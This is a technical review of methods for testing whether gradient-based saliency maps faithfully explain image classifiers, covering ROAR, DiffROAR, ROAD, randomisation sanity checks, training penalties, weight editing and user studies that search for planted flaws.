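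The system was demonstrated on *Space Invaders*, where the joystick moves a cannon from side to side. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero at every pixel, so a saliency map would make the joystick appear to have no effect. The gradient was zero because the cannon's position is a whole number. A tiny push on the joystick does not change it, and a large enough push moves the cannon by a full step. The earlier example, min(1, x1 + x2), was flat only when x1 + x2 exceeded 1, whereas this function is flat everywhere except at the jumps.

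They then drew the cannon so that it could sit between two columns of pixels, with its brightness divided between them. A small change in position now altered the pixels at the cannon's edges, and all of the resulting gradient fell on the cannon. The reverse calculation, from a desired movement to the right back to the joystick, gave +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and zero for "up" and "down".

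The zero gradient is more informative than the repaired one. The repaired gradient highlights the cannon largely because Maier and colleagues applied the repair to the cannon's position, which they could do only because they already knew that the joystick acts through it. Someone trying to discover the wiring would not know where a repair was needed. The repaired gradient is also the derivative of a different function. Maier and colleagues state that they have not yet compared attribution methods on the system or studied a trained game-playing agent. Image classifiers contain few jumps of this kind, but a system that rounds values, applies a threshold or selects one region of an image for closer inspection can have the same problem.

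### Certainty about the network and resemblance to trained ones

The designs that give the most certainty about what a network does involve the least training.

| Design | What is certain | Result for the plain gradient | What was trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label reassignment | High accuracy requires the artefact | Often diffuse; follows the expected share only on watermarked images | ResNet-34, on altered photographs with random labels |
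| Suppressor benchmarks | Which pixels carry information about the label | Marks the suppressor in the linear case | Linear models, a small MLP and a small convolutional network |
| Cut connections | Some cells cannot affect the output | Almost perfect | VGG11 and ResNet18, on ImageNet, before the cuts |
| AttributionLab | Every weight | Not tested | Nothing |
| Differentiable Atari | Every operation | Zero, although the joystick has an effect | Nothing |

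A single hand-built network on which a method fails is enough to refute the claim that the method works for any network, and Zhang and colleagues define their test in this way. Passing such a test proves much less. For example, feature leakage depends on training, so a hand-built network cannot show how common it is.

Label reassignment tests trained networks of a realistic size, but networks trained on random labels may be unusual. The random labels gave them nothing to learn about birds, and they may have memorised irrelevant details of individual photographs, which could itself make their gradients more diffuse. The runs in which both the birds and the artefact predicted the label are closer to ordinary practice, but the correct division of attribution between the two is known only within limits. None of the five designs tests a transformer, the architecture behind most current large models.

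To reduce this distance, Zhou and colleagues suggest that before developers explain a real model, they train other models that are certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. Developers can do this with their own architecture and data. However, a method that finds a planted watermark may still miss a blur or a shift in colour. In the bird experiments, even SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of artefact.

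## Tests on ordinary images by removal, retraining and randomisation

Ordinary photographs, unlike BlockMNIST images, don't come with a list of correct pixels, so researchers have to test saliency maps on them indirectly. The simplest test is to delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and see how far the network's accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the network relied on those pixels.

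However, the network was never trained on images with holes in them, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.68% on intact photographs dropped to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way scored 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

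### Remove and retrain

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes a second round of training:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked t% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture, from random weights, on the altered training images.
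4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Low accuracy is a good result for the attribution method, because it means that the removed pixels held information that a new network needs. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), with five training runs for each setting. For comparison, they included a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which finds edges without a network. The table gives the accuracy (%) after removing 90% of the pixels.

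| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |

SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, did far better than the random ranking. The plain gradient did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets, which is the source of the often-repeated finding that gradients are no better than a random guess.

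However, that finding is about signed gradients, which rank pixels from the most positive derivative to the most negative. The last 10% of pixels therefore have the most negative derivatives, and they may matter just as much. Assumption (A) is about the size of the gradient. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients, which ranks pixels by gradient size, the plain gradient did slightly better than random. ROAR therefore doesn't refute (A), but it supports it only weakly.

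Their results for the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, also suggest that the sign is the problem, because the pixels at both ends of the signed ranking are informative. On Birdsnap, a new network reaches 57.51% accuracy from the 10% of pixels with the highest signed gradients and 56.08% from the 10% with the lowest, but only about 37% from a random 10%.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the "Sign issue" and say it explains much of why attribution methods score so badly on ROAR. Negative attributions often fall on the object, partly because of the softmax. If a patch of fur adds 1 to the logit for "dog" and 2 to the logit for "wolf", it can lower the probability of "dog" even though it raises the "dog" logit. Removing only the most positive pixels leaves such patches in place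 for the new network to learn from. In one of their examples, which uses Integrated Gradients, removing pixels by the absolute size of their attribution lowered accuracy to 6% below the result for random removal. They recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and fine-tuning only the network's final layer instead of retraining the whole network, which they say is about 100 times faster.

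### DiffROAR

ROAR also looks at only one end of the ranking, whereas (A) compares coordinates with large gradients to coordinates with small ones. Shah and colleagues therefore measure both ends. For a ranking A, an architecture M and a percentage k, they define

DiffROAR_M(A, k) = PredPower_M(A_k^top) − PredPower_M(A_k^bot)

where PredPower is the best test accuracy that architecture M can reach on images that keep only the top or bottom k% of the ranking.

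The DiffROAR test starts by training a network and ranking the coordinates of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. It then makes two copies of the dataset, one keeping the top k% of each image's coordinates and the other the bottom k%, with everything else set to zero. A new network is trained on each copy. DiffROAR is the test accuracy of the top-k% network minus that of the bottom-k% network, averaged over five runs. If they score 60% and 50%, DiffROAR is 10 points. A random ranking has an expected score of zero, as does any ranking at k = 100%, where the two copies are identical.

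| Dataset | Architecture | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP with two hidden layers | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP with two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | ResNet50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
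| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet in ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

On the last two datasets, new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. For robust models the reverse was true, often by a wide margin. With one robust SVHN model, the top 5% of pixels gave an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the bottom 5%. Larger perturbation budgets in adversarial training gave larger scores on all four datasets.

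The negative scores do not extend to every convolutional network. At k = 20%, standard training gave about −5% for DenseNet121, 2% for InceptionV3 and 1% for VGG11, compared with roughly 15% for each after adversarial training. Shah and colleagues write that standard models "grossly violate" (A), which fits the ResNets. For the other architectures, it is more accurate to say that the ranking contains almost no information of the kind DiffROAR measures.

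Shah and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they varied the learning rate, momentum and weight decay in retraining, filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, or took gradients of the loss instead of the logit.

Ranking by signed gradients, which multiply each derivative by the sign of its input coordinate, made more difference. For a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this ranking did better than ranking by size when k was below 50%, though robust models still did better. For the standard MLP on Fashion MNIST, it still did only about as well as a random ranking. The appendix's opening summary says that signed gradients fail for robust models too, but this conflicts with the detailed results further on.

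Without retraining, the ResNets show the same contrast between standard and robust models, but standard and robust MLPs both have positive scores. Shah and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to testing on images unlike those the models were trained on, especially when k is small and little of the image remains.

### What a new network can reveal about the old one

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but the test then measures a different network. Shah and colleagues call this the major limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR. They have to assume that the new network learns the same features as the original, and they cite research showing that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. Even if that is true for intact images, a network trained on only a tenth of each image may have to learn different ones.

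Retraining tests whether pixels are discriminative, whereas (A) is about whether the model uses them. A model can use a suppressor that is not discriminative on its own. In Haufe and colleagues' example where the suppressor outweighs the informative feature, the gradient ranks the suppressor first. A new classifier trained only on the suppressor would perform little better than chance, while one trained only on the bottom-ranked feature would perform well. DiffROAR would therefore be strongly negative, even though the gradient describes the original classifier exactly.

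The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining have the same property. Each example has 16 features,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where z and η are random numbers, ε is a little extra noise, and the label says whether z is positive. The vectors a and d are fixed, and a is non-zero only in its first four entries, so only four features carry information about z. Hooker and colleagues removed the other twelve features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until the informative features began to disappear. They conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking.

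But the disturbance η is in all sixteen features, and the best linear model uses the twelve uninformative ones to help cancel it. Accuracy without retraining therefore fell partly because the model did use those twelve. The retrained model could cancel η with the four remaining features. Its accuracy shows that the task can be done without the other twelve, but not that the original model ignored them.

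DiffROAR can also fail when features are redundant. Shah and colleagues describe a dataset in which all the features are positive for one label and negative for the other. Any single feature gives perfect accuracy, so DiffROAR is zero for every ranking. If a network used only the first feature, its gradient would correctly highlight that feature and still score zero. Photographs are also highly redundant, as the 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels shows.

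These scores are averages over a dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods that lists DiffROAR as a variant of ROAR, points out that retraining does not directly assess the explanation of a particular input.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Removing pixels can also add information. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the image, and an attribution method correctly marks the object. After those pixels are removed, a new network trained on the altered images can infer the side from where the pixels are missing. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad ROAR score.

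Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels were removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third could offset the second, but it is close to zero if the mask can be worked out from the altered image, for example when every removed pixel has the same colour.

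To see how much information masks contain, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With the most revealing masks, it identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. These masks came from variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, so the figure for plain gradients may be different. But a mask made from any attribution map for the predicted class can reveal the original network's prediction.

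To make the holes hard to see, they fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and add a little noise. With a fixed fill colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the rankings, so they dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD (remove and debias), takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

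Mask leakage could have affected DiffROAR too. Shah and colleagues' check with random noise does not rule this out, because patches of noise are as easy to spot in a photograph as patches of black. They observe that the top-ranked pixels of robust models tend to show the outline of a fruit or the face of a monkey. The shape of such a mask would reveal the class and raise the robust models' scores. Training a network on the robust models' masks alone would show how much of their 15-point advantage comes from this leakage.

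The pattern of the removed pixels also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. A new network scored 71% after they removed random single pixels, but 28% after they removed one random rectangle of the same total area. Removing scattered pixels lowers the score less because it leaves a coarse version of the whole picture. The test would therefore count the rectangle as a much better explanation, although neither mask depends on a model.

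A 2026 version of the paper blurs attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, yet it lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Mask fragmentation also predicted accuracy closely, with R² between 0.82 and 0.95 across three datasets.

This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that its masks seem to remove whole objects. On ImageNet, removing the 90% of pixels it ranks highest leaves an accuracy of 11%, but keeping only the top 10% gives 63.25%, no better than keeping a random 10%. A ranking that had found the most informative pixels should do well on both tests. The same effect could raise or lower DiffROAR scores, depending on whether the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels are more scattered.

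Later work has not produced an agreed replacement. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that popular scores, including ROAD, are inconsistent across models, datasets and training epochs. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids mask leakage by deleting patches with masks that do not depend on the image or its label, and it matches the training images to the test images.

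### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ask for much less. A map that explains a trained network should at least change when the network does. They propose two checks:

- Replace the network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output down or in one layer at a time, and compare the new map with the original.
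- Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The weight check covered Inception v3 (a convolutional network trained on ImageNet) and small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The label check covered only the small networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both checks, so they pass. Guided Backprop fails because its maps barely changed when the weights were randomised, and they still marked most of the digit when the network was trained on shuffled labels.

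When the top layers were randomised, the signs of the attributions from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input almost immediately stopped resembling the originals at all, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the attribution maps. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are.

Even an untrained convolutional network can produce a plausible-looking gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a flat part of the image, the same positions are active for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different positions become active and the gradient changes. The plain gradient can therefore trace edges that have nothing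 to do with what a network has learned, even though it passes both of the paper's randomisation checks.

These checks and ROAR can contradict each other. Guided Backprop hardly depends on the weights, but when Hooker and colleagues applied SmoothGrad-Squared to it, they got one of the best ROAR scores on Birdsnap, with accuracy falling to 5% after they removed 90% of the pixels. This result is hard to explain if ROAR measures how well a map reflects the model, and easier to explain if ROAR rewards the shape of the mask.

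Failing a randomisation check also doesn't prove that a saliency method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but the digit. A correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a map for a random network may mark it too because nothing else is there. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly.

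So they designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one task, the images contain a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learns to name the digit, and another the added shape. In the other task, each image joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop marked the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for the random network.

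Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is a few example images, but these are enough to show that Guided Backprop depends at least partly on the model. On ordinary photographs, however, its maps for trained and random networks still look the same, so they cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

The outcome can also depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised the weights of a vision transformer with a built-in importance map. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the level expected by chance, which would count as a pass. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

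Researchers still use the weight check, but more cautiously than at first. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges published criticism of it. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, rearranging the pixels of the plain gradient in a fixed, arbitrary order produces a useless map that still passes, because it changes whenever the gradient changes. The check misses feature leakage for the same reason. The gradient of f1, the function that adds up all five signal positions, leaks, but it would be completely different if the weights were random.

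## How training methods change where gradients point

The functions f1 and f2 agree on every data point, but only the gradient of f2 follows the signal. Training determines which kind of function a network learns, so researchers have tried to steer networks towards functions whose gradients are easier to read. Adversarial training does this on BlockMNIST as a side effect. Other methods penalise gradients during training or edit the weights afterwards. It is often hard to tell whether such a method changed what the network depends on or only its gradient map.

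### Penalties on the gradient and on the density

In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on BlockMNIST using their leakage score, the size of the Integrated Gradients attributions in the null block. One method penalises the length of the input gradient of the correct class's logit. They argue that this is too narrow because it smooths only one class's logit at a time.

Their own penalty treats exp(S_k) as an unnormalised density for seeing the input together with class k. Summing over the classes gives an implied density p(x) for the input alone, and its logarithm has the gradient

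∇ log p(x) = Σ_k P_k · ∇S_k

The density penalty averages the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, and adds the length of the resulting vector to the training loss. The table gives the results for an MLP with two hidden layers. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that limit either the Euclidean length of the change to the input or the change to each pixel.

| Training | Leakage score | Accuracy | Attack, Euclidean limit | Attack, per-pixel limit |
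|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, one-step search | 3.324 | 99.02% | 87.48% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, repeated search | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Penalty on second derivatives | 4.258 | 98.48% | 80.06% | 0.00% |
| Density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is not enough to suppress leakage, and the table supports this. The input-gradient penalty makes the network much harder to attack but lowers the leakage score by only 5%. The penalty on second derivatives also helps against one kind of attack but raises the leakage score by 16%.

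The density penalty has the lowest score, but it raises the error rate from 0.88% to 6.95%. Adversarial training with a repeated search achieves nearly the same score with an error rate of 1.03%, so it seems the better choice on this dataset. The density penalty reduces accuracy less on a ResNet-18, where one version lowers leakage from 4.113 to 3.057 and accuracy from 99.48% to 99.16%. The input-gradient penalty is less consistent, and on VGG11 it raises leakage from 3.418 to 3.792.

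Small differences between these scores may mean little. Yang and colleagues tested three implementations of the density penalty that are equivalent in exact arithmetic, and the MLP's leakage scores were 2.259, 2.289 and 2.483. That spread is larger than the effect of the input-gradient penalty on the MLP, and the tables have no error bars.

The paper's explanation for the density penalty's success is also incomplete. When a network is confident in the correct class y, P_y is close to 1 and the weighted average is close to ∇S_y, which the input-gradient penalty already shrinks. The two penalties should therefore differ mainly on images that the network classifies with little confidence. The paper does not show that these images account for the gap.

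### Gradients can change while predictions stay the same

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the saliency map but leaves the probabilities unchanged, and therefore the loss and accuracy too. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) credits Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) with showing that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

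This freedom matters for the density penalty. Let

g(x) = −log Σ_k exp(S_k)

Each new logit then equals log P_k. Their exponentials add up to 1 at every input, so the implied density is flat and the penalty is zero. The classifier's probabilities do not change, but the saliency map changes drastically. If the old logits were 5 and −5, with gradients a and −a, the gradient of the larger logit shrinks from a to about 0.00009·a. The leakage score would probably fall too.

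In the experiment, the density penalty also changed the classifier's predictions, since accuracy fell and resistance to attacks rose. But neither measurement isolates the null block, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 3.657 to 2.259 reflects weaker dependence on that block.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* suggests that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attacks used to train them depend on the gradients. This is reasonable for gradients of the loss, but it does not hold for the gradient of a single logit, which most saliency maps display, because g also cancels out of the loss on attacked images.

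### Editing the weights of a trained network

Yang and colleagues (2026) edit the network after training. They treat a layer with weight matrix W as a memory that maps a feature vector k to an output Wk. They add a rank-one matrix to W so that the features of a corrupted image produce the output that the cleaned image would give. They constrain the edit to limit its effect on other images, and use an attribution score to select which layer to edit.

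| Method on BlockMNIST | Cleaned images | Leakage score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.597 | 99.17% |
| Penalty on Integrated Gradients during training | – | 3.417 | 94.14% |
| Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer | 20 | 2.929 | 98.67% |
| Editing the final layer | 1 | 2.655 | 98.97% |
| Editing the selected layers | 1 | 2.417 | 99.03% |

Editing the image achieves most of the reduction that adversarial training does, with almost no loss of accuracy, but someone has to know which part of the image to clean.

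In the same paper, Yang and colleagues also repaired networks with a planted backdoor, which made them predict a chosen class when an image contained a certain logo. On CIFAR-10, an edit based on one cleaned image reduced the attack's success rate from 99.94% to 1.34%. This drop is direct evidence that the network's behaviour changed, whereas the BlockMNIST experiment has no comparable test.

### Penalising gradients in marked regions

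Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did test behaviour. They ask an expert to mark the input coordinates that should not matter, and add to the loss

λ · Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log P_k)²

where A_d is 1 for marked coordinates and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength. The penalty uses log-probabilities, so a network cannot satisfy it by adding the same function to every logit.

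Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, places a small grey square in a random corner of each digit image. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network trained without the penalty got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Penalizing its gradients on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, matching the same network on ordinary MNIST. Random shades no longer misled the network, so the penalty must have changed what the network used, not just its gradients.

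They also made small colour images in which two independent rules determine the class, one based on the four corners and the other on three pixels in the top row. With standard training, the network always learned the corner rule. Here too, penalising gradients changed which features the network used. When the penalty applied to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

The penalty is not guaranteed to succeed, because it acts only at the training images. A function can be flat at those images and still depend on the marked region. In Decoy MNIST, the ten training shades are 25 brightness levels apart. A network's output could be flat at each of the ten shades and rise steeply between them. Its gradient on the square would then be zero for every training image, even though the shade would decide the answer. The test results show that Ross and colleagues' network did not learn such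 a function, but a larger network might.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) address this in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* by penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training image. If the gradient on the marked coordinates is shorter than δ for all changes to them of length up to ε, no such change can alter the output by more than δ·ε. This follows from integrating the gradient along the straight line from the original input to the changed one. Ghitu and colleagues derive the slightly looser bound δ·ε·(1 + ε/2). A staircase-shaped function would not meet the condition on the gradient if the neighbourhood were wide enough to include a step.

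Finding the true maximum takes too much computation for large networks, so the approach estimates it with random samples, a gradient-based search, or a calculated upper bound. Only the upper bound gives a guarantee, because the other two can miss a steep spot. Across the datasets tested, the approach made about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and marking 20% of the training examples was enough.

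No penalty of this kind could make an accurate BlockMNIST network ignore conflicting digits in the null block. Training can only flatten the response to smaller changes, as in f2.

### Why some gradients look meaningful to people

Robust models often have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning gradients that resemble the object in the picture, while the gradients of standard models look like noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains the difference by how a model responds to different kinds of noise. Natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change along the manifold gives another plausible image, while a change off it adds unnatural noise.

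Their first theorem relates the gradient's direction to the model's sensitivity to off-manifold noise. Small noise u changes the output by approximately ∇f·u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is approximately σ²‖∇f‖². Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise reduces this to σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the model's relative sensitivity to off-manifold noise, which is also the share of the squared gradient norm that lies off the manifold. If off-manifold noise barely changes a model's output, its gradients therefore look like changes between natural images.

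Srinivas and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that robust training favours such models because flattening the function along the manifold makes the classes harder to separate, while flattening it in other directions has little effect on separation. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this argument. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, and trained ResNet18 classifiers with three methods at many strengths. As the strength increased, the classifiers first became less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while their sensitivity to noise along the manifold changed little. At higher strengths they became insensitive to both kinds of noise, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths.

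The measure of "natural" was similarity to the output of a diffusion model, a generative model that learns which changes make a noisy image more realistic. This measure compares the classifier's gradient with the data, not with what the classifier uses, and the two can differ greatly. If the function g were a large multiple of the log-density of natural images, every logit gradient would look natural, but no prediction would change. Conversely, the noisy gradient of a standard model is an accurate derivative of a function that does respond to noise.

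In their second theorem, Srinivas and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gradients of the best possible classifier mark only the signal and never the distractor, which they define as the largest part of the input that is independent of the label. The suppressor examples contradict this, because the best classifier's gradient in those examples marks a channel of pure noise. The claim holds for a fixed division of the input into signal and distractor if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class.

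BlockMNIST fits the claim better. For an image with a 1 at the bottom, the most similar images of the other class have a 0 at the bottom and the same pattern on top. If each image carries a little random noise, the evidence for "1" over "0" therefore depends almost entirely on the bottom half. The best classifier's gradient would then be close to zero in the null block, like a robust network's.

Another test of the claim used MNIST images with the letter "A" added as a distractor. A standard network's output already changed less when noise was added to the letter than when it was added to the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This is better evidence of which features a network uses than the resemblance of the maps, because it measures changes in the output.

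### Sparse maps, and what they cost

Robust models' maps also concentrate on fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a proof of why this happens in two-layer ReLU networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the worst change to a nearly linear function is ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Training against such attacks therefore works much like a penalty on that sum, which tends to push small gradient entries to zero. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier that, among those optimal for the data, minimizes a combination of this sum and a measure of complexity.

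In the ten-coordinate example, the sum is 10 for f1 and 3 for f2 at every data point, so the penalty favors f2. However, the theorem doesn't cover this example, because it assumes that every possible input has some chance of occurring. Under that assumption, the usual cross-entropy loss has only one optimal classifier, so there are no ties for the penalty to break. The theorem is informative for losses that allow ties. It explains why the maps are sparse, but it doesn't establish whether they mark the right pixels. The sparse gradient of f2 still omits positions where a full-sized signal would change the answer.

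Adversarial training reduces accuracy more on photographs than on BlockMNIST. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report that it lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The saliency maps became sparser and changed less when random noise was added to the image. But on all three datasets in the study, the maps changed more relative to the change in the logits, so two images with almost the same output could have noticeably different maps.

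Blurring an early layer's feature maps during adversarial training reduced this last problem, though only barely on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNette by a further four points. In a user study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, but they are not evidence that it is faithful, because the participants could not see what the network had computed.

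### Adapting a model to ignore distractors

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, give up on the gradient map and adapt the model to a different kind of explanation. Their method, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a model's output when a uniform colour replaces all the others. An ordinary model may react to the colour itself, which would make this test unreliable. DiET therefore alternates between two steps:

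1. Keep the model fixed and shrink each image's mask of retained pixels as far as possible without changing the output much.
2. Keep the masks fixed and train the model to give the same output on masked and full images, while staying close to the original model's predictions.

This paper defines a distractor more strictly than the other 2023 paper does. It requires the retained pixels to carry all the information about the label, so a suppressor counts as signal.

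The tests of DiET used two datasets with planted features. Hard MNIST places a digit on a coloured background with smaller digits and patches of noise. In the chest X-ray set, every "normal" image has a faint patch of noise. A ResNet18's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when this patch was moved to the "pneumonia" images, so the model relied on it completely. The table gives the overlap between each method's top pixels and the planted feature, where 1 is perfect. For the last two columns, the models were first trained to have gradients that point to the top-left corner, without losing accuracy. FullGrad, one of the methods compared, combines input gradients with the gradients of the network's bias terms.

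| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray | Hard MNIST, manipulated | Chest X-ray, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET mask | 0.461 | 0.821 | 0.454 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 | 0.333 | 0.004 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The plain gradient clearly failed in the X-ray case, because the model's behaviour had already shown that the patch decided the class. The manipulated models show that someone who controls training can also make the gradient point almost anywhere.

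DiET's masks are much better, but they explain the adapted model rather than the original. The two models make the same prediction on at least 99.5% of images but may still use different features. On Hard MNIST, masking the distractors changed the original model's output about four times as much as the adapted model's (0.107 against 0.027), so DiET altered how the model responds to the background. It may have removed a dependence that an investigator wanted to find.

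The shape of the masks could also carry information, as in ROAR, because DiET trains the model on masked images. The masks overlap with the planted features, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation on these two datasets, but there is no such check for ordinary photographs. DiET also needs the training data and full access to the model. The comparisons appear to use the original model's gradients, so they don't show whether the adapted model's gradients mark the planted features better.

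## Trials in which people or methods search for a planted flaw

In most of the tests so far, researchers check whether a map agrees with a region they already know. An auditor has a harder job because they don't know which region to check, whether the model has a flaw, or whether any of the available images would show it. Some researchers have therefore planted flaws in models and tested whether people can find them using attribution maps, or whether the maps contain enough information to reveal them.

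### Deciding whether a dog classifier is ready to sell

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breeds, and attribution maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

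The classifier was a ResNet-50 for ten breeds. Besides a sound model, the study included four faulty conditions:

- A model trained on images in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles.
- A model trained on random labels.
- A model with random weights in its last layer.
- The sound model applied to breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants firmly rejected the last three. With the plain gradient, the median rating for the model trained on random labels was 1. But most participants said they had decided from the predictions rather than the maps, which is reasonable, since anyone who knows dog breeds can see when a label is wrong.

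The background flaw is a better test of the maps. The test images had the same backgrounds as the training images, so the predictions probably contained little evidence of the flaw. The table shows the mean ratings.

| Map | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

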